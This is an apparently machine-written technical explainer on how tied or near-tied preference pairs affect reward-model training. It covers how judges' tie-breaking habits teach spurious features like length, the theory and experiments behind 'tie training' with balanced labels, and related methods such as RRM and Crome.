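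The Ties score can detect arbitrary preferences that are large compared with the reward difference between right and wrong answers, but it doesn't measure overconfidence in the sense of unbounded gaps. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten makes the Bradley-Terry probabilities far more extreme but leaves the score unchanged, because margin and spread grow together.

Malik and colleagues deliberately flipped labels in one of their training sets and got reward models that performed poorly, but flipping labels across all pairs measures the damage to pairs that have a winner, not the effect of ties. If a researcher flips 20% of labels at random, a response that used to win 95% of the time wins only 77%, so a clear pair loses much of its information. A tied pair loses nothing, because its label was already random. Isolating the effect of ties would take two training sets that differ only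 in how the tied pairs were labelled.

### What limits memorisation

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. In a single pass, each label updates the network only once, so it can't reinforce its own effect. Zhu and colleagues prove for their small example that after one training step from equal scores, the gap between two responses' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). A response compared only once has at most one net win, so it can't overtake one with hundreds of net wins.

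Developers have typically trained reward models for one pass for this reason, but Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can help. Of the 18 best models in their comparison of base models and datasets, eight had trained for two passes. This need not contradict the rising loss that Zhu and colleagues observed, because most of RewardBench 2, the benchmark they used, tests only whether the right response gets the highest score. If all of a model's score gaps double, it ranks responses exactly as before, but its loss on new labels may be much higher.

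A second safeguard is to give the loss a minimum. The table shows where the gap on one pair settles if the network can adjust it freely.

| Training rule | Labels on the pair | Best-fitting gap | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | one | no limit | approaches 100% |
| Label softened to 90% | one | 2.20 | 90% |
| Penalty of 0.05 × gap² | one | 1.63 | 84% |
| Ordinary loss | five, split 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
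| Ordinary loss | five, split 3 to 2 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Ordinary loss | two, one each way | 0 | 50% |

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, for example to 90%, whether the two responses are nearly tied or one is clearly better. When Xie and colleagues tried it, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 72.3% to 70.0% with one base model and from 75.2% to 74.4% with another. If judges report how sure they are, the softening can depend on their confidence. Afsharrad and colleagues review an existing method that assigns 95% to the strongest of four grades of preference and 65% to the weakest, which caps the gap at 2.9 for the strongest grade and 0.6 for the weakest. They object that such percentages are arbitrary, and their own method learns the boundaries between grades instead.

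Iterative data smoothing, a method from Zhu and colleagues, softens labels without further input from the judges. After each pass, it moves every label part of the way toward the model's current prediction. On a pair with one label, the gap grows while the label falls toward the model's prediction. If both adjust at the same rate, the paper's equations have them meet at a gap of 0.40 and a label of 60%. The model learns pairs with many comparisons faster, before their labels have softened much. This timing matters because, for pairs with labels in both directions, the equations settle only at a gap of zero, so training for too long would erase real preferences along with accidental ones. In the paper's experiments on the HH-RLHF prompts, the loss on new comparisons kept falling where ordinary training had begun to overfit.

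Collecting several labels per pair addresses the cause more directly. Three judges flipping fair coins all agree a quarter of the time, and five all agree about 6% of the time. In every other case the labels conflict, and the best-fitting gap is finite. Developers commonly reduce the labels to a majority vote, which loses this benefit because a 3 to 2 split is then treated in training the same as a single clear win.

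Keeping the individual labels also lets a model learn how much annotators vary. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each response, using all the annotators' verdicts, including ties. On MultiPref, these models picked the preferred response about 66% of the time, as often as an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels, but they were better at spotting pairs that strongly divided the annotators. Given one such pair and one other pair, they identified the divided one 62% of the time. Picking the pair with the smaller reward gap under the ordinary model was right only 46% of the time, which is worse than chance.

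## How leaning tie-breaks teach spurious features

A judge who finds two answers equally good but has to pick a winner may choose by whatever difference is easiest to see, such as which one is longer, sounds more confident, flatters the user or comes first. If many judges rely on the same difference, the labels on tied pairs contain a real pattern, and a reward model that learns it predicts the labels better. The feature is spurious because it predicts the labels without making a response better. Its correlation with the labels comes from a habit the judges share, so it doesn't fade as the dataset grows, as a chance correlation would.

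### When the longer answer wins 60% of ties

Suppose a dataset contains many tied pairs like the two egg answers, and the longer answer wins 60% of them. Judges would produce this rate if they picked the longer answer in just one tie out of five and flipped a fair coin in the other four. Let w be the extra reward that the model gives the longer answer of a pair. The best-fitting w is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, the same as for a 60/40 split that arises by chance. With a chance split, more data would bring w closer to zero, but here it brings w closer to 0.405. A lean of 55% would give a w of 0.20, and a lean of 70% would give 0.85.

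Real datasets also contain clear pairs, including some in which a short answer is clearly better than a longer one, but these do little to correct the weight on length. A pair with a reward gap of 0 pushes on the weight with a strength of 0.5, while a pair with a gap of 3 pushes with a strength of only 0.05, so one tie pushes about as hard as ten clear pairs.

The table gives the weight on length that best fits 1,000 ties and 1,000 clear pairs. The longer answer wins 60% of the ties and half of the clear pairs. Each row assumes a different size for the gap due to quality on the clear pairs.

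| Quality gap on clear pairs | Push from a clear pair | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| no limit | none | 0.405 |

Before the model has learned anything about quality, the clear pairs count as much as the ties and halve the weight on length. As the model learns to tell good answers from bad ones, the clear pairs affect that weight less. If the better answer wins every clear pair, the quality gap keeps growing until the ties alone set the weight on length.

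The clear pairs matter almost as little when they also favour length. If the longer answer wins 70% of them, because detail is often useful, the weight on length is 0.62 with a quality gap of 0 but only 0.41 with a gap of 3. All this assumes that the reward model can detect quality. If it can't, the gaps on clear pairs stay small and those pairs continue to influence the weight.

A weight of 0.405 can't reverse the order of two answers that differ by 3 in quality, so a test made of clear pairs would not reveal it. But it makes a short answer that is 0.3 better in quality than a long one score 0.1 lower.

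### Mean bias and correlation leakage

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses more generally when preference training gives weight to features that don't matter. The paper splits the features of a response into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which don't. The result covers any number of each, but one causal feature (quality) and one spurious feature (length) are enough to see how it works.

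For each training pair, let q be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and let l be the winner's length minus the loser's, so l is negative when the shorter response won. The policy is log-linear, so the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt. DPO then amounts to logistic regression on q and l. With β = 1, the loss on a pair is −log σ(aq + wl), where a and w are the changes training makes to the weights on quality and length.

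The sigmoid makes this loss hard to solve in general, so Moya and colleagues assume that all the gaps are small. They call this the local regime. The push 1 − σ(gap) is then close to the straight line ½ − gap/4. At the best fit, the pushes on each weight average out to zero, which gives two linear equations. E stands for the average over all training pairs:

E[q²] a + E[ql] w = 2 E[q]

E[ql] a + E[l²] w = 2 E[l]

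Solving them for the weight on length gives

w = 2 (E[q²] E[l] − E[ql] E[q]) / (E[q²] E[l²] − E[ql]²)

By their Theorem 4.1, w is generically nonzero if either E[l] or E[ql] is nonzero, provided that the leads in quality and length aren't perfectly redundant. "Generically" means except when the two terms in the numerator happen to cancel. The E[l] term is the mean spurious bias, which arises when winners are longer or shorter than losers on average. The E[ql] term is correlation leakage, which arises when the leads in length and quality go together.

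Leaning tie-breaks teach a spurious feature through the mean bias. In a tied pair q is zero, so the pair adds nothing to E[ql]. If l is 1 for the 60% of ties that the longer answer won and −1 for the rest, E[l] is 0.2 and E[l²] is 1. On the ties alone, the second equation gives w = 0.4, close to the exact value of 0.405. Adding an equal number of clear pairs in which length is unrelated to which answer wins halves E[l] to 0.1 and w to 0.2, as in the first row of the table.

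The linear equations can't reproduce the later rows. At a gap of 3, they give a push of −0.25 instead of the true 0.05, so in the approximation clear pairs never lose their influence. The theorem applies while the model's gaps are still small, and it understates how much ties matter once the model has learned the clear pairs.

Leakage can occur without ties or mistaken labels. Suppose the better response wins every comparison. In half the pairs it leads by 3 in quality and is longer by 1, and in the other half it leads by 1 in quality and is shorter by 1. The longer response wins half the time, so there is no mean bias. But the equations give a = 1 for quality and w = −1 for length, so the model learns to prefer shorter responses. This happens because the linear approximation pulls every reward gap toward 2, whatever the difference in quality. Quality alone would make the first gap three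 times the second, and a penalty on length makes them equal. A gap of 2 is too large for the approximation to be accurate, but the exact loss leads to the same preference. If training continues indefinitely, both weights keep growing in magnitude and their ratio approaches the same value, −1.

A model can learn spurious features without forced ties, but not every correlation between length and quality causes this. If the winner's average lead in length is proportional to its lead in quality, mean bias and leakage cancel and w is zero. The exact loss also gives length no weight if the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with quality as the only influence, and the reward model can represent quality correctly. Theorem 4.1 treats such cases as exceptions, but preference training normally assumes the second. A leaning tie-break violates that assumption because it lets length affect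 which response wins.

The theorem's equations use only the averages, whatever produced the labels, so they still apply when tie-breaks lean. Leaning tie-breaks may seem to violate the theorem's assumption that human preferences don't change when only spurious features do, but Moya and colleagues themselves mention annotators who prefer longer responses of equal quality as a source of spurious features. They also warn that labelling ties in a single direction "injects bias".

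### Why more comparisons don't help

Moya and colleagues then ask what happens when the trained model meets new pairs in which length and winning are related differently. They score a model by the average log-probability it gives to the actual winners, and its suboptimality is how far it falls short of the best possible score on the new pairs. Theorem 5.3 states that, with high probability,

suboptimality ≤ shift term + estimation term

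The estimation term comes from having only n training pairs. It shrinks roughly as 1/√n, apart from a remainder that depends on the strength of regularisation. The shift term is the shortfall a model would still have if it were trained on infinitely many pairs of the same kind, so collecting more can't reduce it.

In the 60% example, the new pairs can be the same tied pairs, labelled fairly. The best possible loss on them is 0.693, from a model that ignores length. A model with a length weight of 0.405 has a loss of 0.714, so the shift term is about 0.02. If the relationship reversed and the shorter answer won 60% of the new pairs, the same model would have a loss of 0.754 when 0.673 is possible, and the shift term would rise to 0.08. If the new labels favoured longer answers exactly as the old ones did, the shift term would be zero, so a developer who tests only on fresh labels from the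 same judges will see no problem.

The theorem controls the estimation term with four assumptions. The feature differences and the changes in the weights must be bounded, the gaps must be small in both settings, and the new pairs must not vary much in directions that the training pairs hardly covered. The shift term persists as long as training on more data converges to the best fit for the biased labels. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks, where the equations no longer hold exactly. Their remedy is to add a different kind of data, ties with balanced labels.

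### How AI judges treat closely matched responses

This matters in practice only if judges lean toward certain features when quality is equal. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with pairs of responses designed to tie. They had GPT-4 write responses that followed three formatting instructions that a program could check. GPT-4 then rewrote each response to sound more assertive, use more words or flatter the user, while still following the instructions. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families compared the versions in both orders and had to choose which followed the formatting instructions better.

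The judges could declare a tie and were instructed to ignore length, but they declared ties in only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs, and their choices favoured the restyled versions. When the same models scored each version separately on a scale from 1 to 7, the two scores were identical in 84.6% to 93.2% of pairs. Apparently the models found no difference in quality when they scored responses one at a time, but picked a winner when they compared them. In another test, the researchers gave the assertive tone only to responses that broke some of the instructions, and the tone misled the judges most when the difference in quality was small.

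*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports similar behavior in UniSRM, a judge of synthetic speech. UniSRM gave a clip almost the same score with or without an extra second of silence at each end, but it chose the padded clip in only 7% of direct comparisons. Training on such comparisons would give the extra silence a weight of about −2.6. Other speech judges gave mixed results or many ties, so this bias against added silence isn't general.

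When two answers are nearly equal in quality, AI judges' verdicts are often steadier than coin flips. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yet each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three in ten of the pairs, which would practically never happen with fair coins. On other pairs, the verdicts split almost evenly. The study is small, and a steady verdict could reflect a real difference that the scores were too coarse to show.

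A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the model Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, among the highest of the judges tested, but was also one of the most biased by the order of the responses. Swapping the two responses would expose this bias, which repeating the comparison in the same order would miss.

Position is the most studied of these habits, and some evidence suggests it matters more when the responses are close in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected more than 150,000 evaluations from 15 AI judges. When the quality gap was large, the judges were more likely to stick to their choice after the order of the responses was swapped. However, the study estimated the gap from the same verdicts and counted a pair as a tie if the swap changed the judge's choice. A judge that always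 picks the first response would therefore make every pair look equal in quality, so part of the relationship comes from how the gap was measured.

An independent measure of quality gives a weaker result. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) compared pairs of research papers and used the difference between their review scores as the quality gap. When the gap was larger, AI verdicts were more consistent after the order of the papers was swapped. The effect was statistically significant but small.

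If the responses are shuffled, position bias only adds random noise to the labels. It becomes harmful if the order is correlated with some feature of the responses. For instance, if a pipeline always puts the newer model's response first and raters tend to pick the first response in a near-tie, the reward model can learn to favour the newer model's style.

A judge can also have both a position habit and a length habit. Suppose a judge picks the first response in 80% of ties and the longer one in the rest. With shuffled order, the longer response wins 60% of the time, just as it did with coin flips. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a similar mixture. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma picked the first response in about 88% of its choices. Among pairs whose winner didn't change, the preferences associated with the judge's model family were about three times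 as strong as in the full data.

Judge models also differ in how strongly they favour length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 percentage points more than human judges did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. These figures cover all pairs, so they don't measure how much the models favour length on ties. The baseline is also human choices, which may themselves favour length.

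### Preference for a model's own answers

A judge might also break ties in favour of text that resembles its own. This is harder to establish, because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each judge's scores with separate reference judgements of quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether, on questions the judge got wrong, it prefers its own wrong answer more often than a wrong answer from a similar model. Without this comparison, uncertainty on hard questions can look like self-preference.

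Studies that try to separate judges' self-preference from answer quality disagree. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than other judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places and did not correspond to the quality of the judges' own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the selections and for differences between judges. The studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Neither settles whether self-preference grows as the quality gap narrows, as it would if it mainly broke ties.

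### Evidence from human judges

People tend to prefer longer responses. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators gave higher ratings to longer responses, up to the length at which repetition became a problem. But the ratings weren't limited to near-equivalent responses, so we can't tell whether annotators used length to break ties or liked the useful detail in longer responses.

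*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of length, because it changed which response was longer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal work at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between two outputs at a time, with no option to declare a tie. The better output was almost always longer. For 300 of these comparisons, the researchers kept the excellent output but generated a new, longer version of the weaker one, and the same lawyers judged again. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

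Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, so they estimate the effect of length at about 13 points, half the fall in the win rate when the lengths are reversed. If lawyers used length mainly to break ties, the effect should be larger when the outputs are closer in quality. But the estimated effect is smaller for excellent against good outputs (9.6 points) than for excellent against intermediate ones (15.8 points). The outputs in the second group also differed more in length, which may explain some of the difference.

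If the 9.6 points applied to outputs of exactly equal quality, the longer one would win about 60% of forced choices, the same rate as in the worked example. That is an extrapolation, since none of the pairs was known to be tied. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis, which would justify some of the preference for length.

People may also be less consistent than AI judges when they see little difference between responses, which would weaken any lean. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left that category out of their model tests. But inconsistent choices can still lean. Someone who picks the longer response 60% of the time, independently on each occasion, would repeat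 a choice only 52% of the time.

Researchers still need to measure how often people pick the longer response when they must choose between two that other careful judges have independently found equal. This would take many such pairs, with each feature of interest varied separately, because length, confidence and formatting often change together. Running the same pairs with and without a tie button would also show whether the people who lean towards a feature are the ones who would have pressed the button. Until someone collects such data, the 60% in the example is a plausible but unmeasured figure for human labellers.

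## Why balanced labels on ties can remove spurious features

If judges pick the longer egg answer in 60% of ties, a reward model learns to give length a weight of 0.405, and more labels from the same judges won't change that. Adding tied pairs in which the longer answer wins exactly half the time lowers the weight. Moya and colleagues turned this into a method called tie training, in which the developer deliberately adds arbitrary labels to the data.

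They define a tie pair as two responses to the same prompt with equal true quality. To be useful, the two must also differ in some spurious feature, such as length. The developer picks the winner of each tie pair at random and mixes these pairs with ordinary comparisons. The loss doesn't change, and nothing in the data identifies the ties. A judge who has to choose between equal responses, and does so truly at random, produces the same kind of data, so some forced choices may improve a reward model.

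### How a coin flip lowers a weight

Balanced labels pull the reward gap toward zero, as in the example of the thousand judges who flipped coins over the egg answers. At a length weight of 0.405, a win for the long answer raises the weight with a push of 0.4, and a win for the short answer lowers it with a push of 0.6, so equal numbers of wins reduce the weight overall.

The pushes differ because the loss is convex (its curve bends upward everywhere). Compared with scoring both answers equally, scoring the long answer 0.405 higher lowers the loss by 0.18 when that answer wins and raises it by 0.22 when it loses. Over many fair flips, any preference for length therefore raises the total loss.

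Changing the weight on quality does not change the loss on this pair, because the two answers are equally good. Training can reduce that loss only by shrinking the weights on the features that differ between them.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 ties in which the longer answer won 600 times. Adding 1,000 balanced ties brings the total to 1,100 wins in 2,000 pairs, and the best-fitting weight on length drops from 0.405 to 0.20. Adding 3,000 instead brings the weight down to 0.10. The weight approaches zero as the developer adds more balanced ties, but it never becomes negative.

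Ties with a larger difference in length reduce the weight more. If the answers in each added tie differ twice as much in length as those in the original pairs, 1,000 ties bring the weight down to 0.08. Doubling the difference doubles both the gap that the weight produces and how far each push moves the weight, so for small gaps, the effect of a tie grows with the square of the difference.

### How much the weight falls

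Corollary 6.3 in the paper turns this into a formula. Let α be the share of strict pairs, which are the ordinary comparisons with a preferred response, so that 1 − α is the share of ties. Let λ be the average squared difference in the spurious feature within strict pairs, and s² the same average within ties. Then

new weight / old weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s²)

With 25% ties and s² equal to 5λ, the right-hand side is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375, so a length weight of 0.405 would fall to 0.15 or less.

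| Share of ties | Bound if s² = λ | Bound if s² = 5λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The corollary assumes that spurious features vary equally and independently of one another. Theorem 6.2 drops that assumption. First, it shows that spurious features account for no more of the variation in reward gaps after tie training than before, and usually for less. Second, if the spurious features later stop predicting which response is better, the resulting change in the model's performance is no larger than the worst case for a model trained without ties. Third, the bound on suboptimality from Theorem 5.3 still holds, with the shift term calculated for the tie-trained model.

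Like Theorem 4.1, these results assume that reward gaps are small. The proof also relies on Moya and colleagues' Assumption D.2, which is roughly that adding ties does not strengthen the influence in the strict pairs that gives the spurious features their weight.

With a single spurious feature and exact ties, the condition turns out to be unnecessary. Exact ties have no difference in quality, and balanced labels make the winner's average lead in length zero, so ties change only one term in the linear equations for the weights, the average of l². Solving the equations again gives

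new weight / old weight = αD / (αD + (1 − α) E[q²] s²), where D = E[q²] E[l²] − E[ql]²

This ratio is always below 1, and it is never larger than the bound in the corollary.

The same calculation shows that balanced ties also reduce correlation leakage. In the earlier leakage example, the model learned a weight of −1 for length and 1 for quality. With 25% ties and s² equal to 5, the length weight shrinks to −0.32 and the quality weight drops to 0.86, closer to the 0.8 it would have if length weren't an input. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five quality features and five spurious ones. As they added ties, the quality weights moved about 80% of the way to the values they would have had without the spurious features.

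The choice of ties matters more when there are several spurious features. Suppose judges tend to prefer longer responses, and longer responses also tend to contain bulleted lists. If the added ties differ in length but never in their use of lists, training lowers the weight on length, and the model can recover some of its accuracy on the biased labels by giving weight to lists instead. Ties that differ in many features at once leave fewer features that can substitute for length.

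### Tests with reversed correlations

In linear models, where the assumptions hold, the measured reductions followed the formula. Neural networks are a harder test because they don't keep quality and spurious features in separate weights. Moya and colleagues passed both kinds of feature through a fixed random network and trained a second network on the scrambled output. The spurious features rose and fell with quality in the training data, but this correlation was reversed in the test data.

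Without ties, the trained network picked the better option only about 25% of the time on the reversed data, much worse than guessing. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%, although the ties made little difference in the smallest training sets. The network still used the spurious features to some extent. In a separate test, its accuracy was about 45 points higher when those features agreed with quality than when they conflicted, compared with a gap of about 70 points without ties.

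The language-model experiment used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, including street number, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the 5,000 strict training pairs.

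To make each tie, the researchers paired two hotels of nearly equal quality and labelled one the winner at random. In informative ties, one hotel had the most attractive values for all seven spurious attributes and the other had the least attractive. In uninformative ties, the spurious attributes still followed quality, so the two hotels also looked alike. Ties made up 30% of the training data in both cases.

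| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties had about 2,100 more training pairs than the model without ties, but extra data can't be the whole explanation. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, yet the informative ties helped much more on the reversed test. In the neural-network experiment, adding strict pairs didn't help at all.

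A fairly small number of ties gave much of the benefit. In a separate series of runs, adding about 560 ties to the 5,000 strict pairs, so that ties made up 10% of the data, raised accuracy on the reversed test from 64.1% to 75.5%. When ties made up 50%, accuracy reached 86.4%.

In the table, the model trained on informative ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, even though a model that ignored the spurious attributes should do equally well on both. The test sets may differ in difficulty. When the attributes are random, two hotels of similar quality can look very different, so even a slight remaining preference for large lobbies can change the choice. When the correlation is reversed, hotels of similar quality look alike. The model may also have learned to prefer small lobbies, which would raise its score on the reversed test.

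### Choosing which ties to add

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same reward. If the rewards differ by m, training pushes the gap toward zero with an average strength of σ(m) − ½, which grows with the gap but never exceeds ½.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this fact to pick a few useful ties from a large pool. They train a model on the strict pairs, use it to rank the candidate ties, and then train a fresh model on the strict pairs plus the top-ranked ties.

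Their more exact ranking estimates each tie's influence, which is how much adding it would reduce the part of the reward gaps that comes from spurious features. A tie has a large influence if its gap is large and the resulting change in weights works against the spurious features the model relies on, after accounting for how much the rest of the data limits that change. Some ties have a negative influence and increase that reliance. When the total weight of the added ties in training is small, their influences add up, so by Theorem 2 the best choice is the ties with the highest influence. With more weight, their effects overlap, because training on one tie also closes the gap on similar ones.

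Calculating influence takes a lot of computation, and the exact formula requires knowing which features are spurious. The faster ranking needs only the size of the model's reward gap on each tie. Theorem 3 states that this is the best ranking based on the gaps alone, provided that the spurious differences among the candidates follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in ordinary pairs. The expected benefit of a tie is then proportional to m(σ(m) − ½), where m is the size of the gap, so a tie with a gap of 2 has about 3.3 times the expected benefit of a tie with a gap of 1. The tie with the larger gap produces a stronger push and is also more likely to involve the features the model relies on.

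Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested the rankings on a new version of the hotel task and on an emoji task. The emoji task used real pairs of answers from a safety dataset, in which the safe answer always won. The researchers inserted small blue diamonds into the answers, usually more into the safe one. Each tie paired a safe answer containing its diamonds with the same answer without them. For hotels, each tie paired a hotel's profile with a copy that had another hotel's seven spurious attributes. Each task had a pool of 2,000 ties, and the table compares adding 500 at random with adding the 500 that had the largest gaps.

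| Task | Test correlation | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Hotels | removed | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Emojis | reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Emojis | removed | 77.5% | 81.3% |

The first hotel experiment left open whether the model had merely learned the opposite preference. The rows with the correlation removed address this doubt, because such a model would improve on the reversed test but not on these rows. The reward gaps also shrank. On new pairs of equally good hotels, the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) was 5.2 without ties, 2.3 with 500 random ties and 1.2 with 500 selected ties.

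The simple ranking by gap did about as well as the influence ranking on hotels and better on emojis. Selection also helped in a single run of each task with a larger model, Qwen3-4B. With 500 ties, its accuracy on reversed hotels was 27% when the ties were chosen at random and 63% when they were the ones with the largest gaps.

Tie training can reduce accuracy on data that resemble the training set, where the spurious feature predicts the winner. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on such data fell from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis but did not fall for hotels.

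Adding ties to a model already trained on the strict pairs worked less well than starting training afresh. With all 2,000 hotel ties, accuracy with the correlation removed was 87%, compared with 96% for the fresh start. The typical gap between equally good hotels was 5.7, slightly larger than before the ties were added. *Selective Tie Learning* warns that higher accuracy doesn't prove that such a model has become less sensitive to the spurious attributes. One possible explanation is that the extra training included a second pass over the strict pairs, which tends to widen all gaps. Gaps due to quality could then have grown faster than gaps due to the spurious attributes, which would raise accuracy without making the model indifferent between equal hotels.

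Ranking by gap is safe in these tasks because the researchers built the pairs to be equal. If human judges had labelled the pairs as equal instead, some labels would be wrong, and a large gap might reflect a real difference in quality. The ranking would then favour the false ties. Treating pairs as ties because a reward model scores them equally would select pairs that provide little training signal. For example, ten reward models scored the two replies about running almost equally, so training on that pair with balanced labels would change them very little. The most useful ties are equally good pairs that the model scores very differently, and finding them requires a judgement of quality that doesn't come from the model.

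### Ties built from unrelated prompts

Both tie-training papers built their language-model ties from known spurious features. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids relying on known features by pairing responses with the wrong prompt. If someone asks how to boil an egg, a long answer about tax returns and a short one about Paris are equally useless. A reward model that prefers the long one must be responding to something other than how well the response answers the question.

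They call these pairs neutral and label them as ties, with a target probability of 0.5 for each response. For a Bradley-Terry model, this soft label gives the same loss as labeling the pair once in each direction and averaging the two losses. The loss is therefore lowest when both responses get the same reward, even if the pair appears only once. The method also adds pairs in which only one response was written for the prompt, and labels that response as the winner.

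Liu and colleagues started with about 700,000 comparisons, in which the longer response won about 60% of the time. The recipe yields 14 extra pairs for each original one. To reduce the number, they took a random half of the extra pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction missed the target by at least 0.2. For neutral pairs, this means the model gave one response at least a 70% chance of winning, or a gap of 0.85 or more. The filter therefore selects ties with large gaps, much as the ranking in *Selective Tie Learning* does.

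The new reward model, trained from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary one. Its accuracy was higher on hard chat questions (66% versus 52%) but lower on reasoning (91% versus 95%). Policies trained with DPO on labels from the two reward models differed more. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, using the new reward model's labels raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened its average answer from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

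The neutral pairs contributed little to these gains. When the researchers left them out and kept the pairs of relevant and irrelevant responses, the adjusted win rate was still 51.7% and the average length 1,722 characters. The score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, was slightly higher without them (8.44 compared with 8.31). The relevant-against-irrelevant pairs also weaken the link between length and winning, because the irrelevant response is often longer. They may have removed most of the length bias already, leaving little for the neutral pairs to remove.

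The theory of tie training doesn't cover neutral pairs either, because it requires both responses in a tie to have the same quality features. But the answers about tax and Paris differ in content as well as length. Balanced labels on such a pair can change the weights on features that matter for other prompts.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that combines neutral pairs with deliberate changes in quality. Crome asks a language model which attributes make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Rewriting can change other things too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore attaches the same two versions to an unrelated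 question and labels them as a tie, which trains the reward model not to reward length itself.

Crome raised average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4% over the baselines, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the ties contributed. Tie training is the only one of the three approaches that has been tested with just ties added to the data.

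### Objections to tie training

Moya and colleagues argue that the responses in a tie can differ in quality, as long as that difference is small compared with the difference in spurious features. They accept that true quality is hidden. Requiring exact equality would seem to make tie training depend on measuring it, and a developer who could do that wouldn't need judges to compare responses.

In one simulation of near-ties, the researchers set the variance of the quality differences to 0.1 and that of the spurious differences to 5. With 25% such ties, the equations imply that the quality weights shrink by about 3%, while the bound for the spurious weights is still 0.375. But the researchers don't have a general answer for how unequal the responses can be before the method stops working. If one response in a supposed tie is much better, balanced labels teach the model to ignore a real difference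 in quality.

They suggest three ways of finding ties. If the developer knows which feature is spurious, a program or another model can change that feature directly. If the developer has only a list of suspects, such as verbosity and formatting, rewriting can vary each one while keeping the content the same. If the developer has no suspects, pairs built from unrelated prompts can cover many features at once, although the theory doesn't strictly apply to them.

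Whoever decides which responses are equal may share the bias, which is a harder problem. If a careful judge unknowingly counts extra length as worth 0.3 points of quality, they will call a long answer equal to a short one that is really 0.3 points better. Balanced labels then teach the reward model to score the two equally, which it can do by giving length a weight of 0.3. If hurried judges had already taught it a weight of 0.405, adding these ties would lower the weight toward 0.3 but not to zero.

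Tie training can therefore remove the part of a bias that is present in the ordinary labels but not shared by careful judges. It may help with responses that look good at a glance but not on inspection. It can't help with responses that fool even the most careful judge available, because that judge will never report a tie between such a response and one that is actually just as good.

Labelling a pair of nearly equal responses by coin flip gives up a little information about quality, but it keeps any habit of favouring length out of the label. If a careful judge instead decided which response was slightly better, a correct label would carry some of that information. Such labels would also reduce the weight on length if the better response were the longer one only half the time. But at equal scores, a pair with a quality difference of 0.2 pushes the quality weight only a fifth as hard as a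 pair with a difference of 1, and a habit of favouring length is most likely to determine the judge's answer when the responses are nearly equal.

A developer could instead collect pairs in which the better response is also the shorter one. These pairs reduce the weight on length faster than ties do, because every label pushes in the same direction. But enough of them would teach the model to prefer short answers. They also require the developer to identify the spurious feature in advance, whereas a tie reduces the weight on any feature in which the two responses differ.

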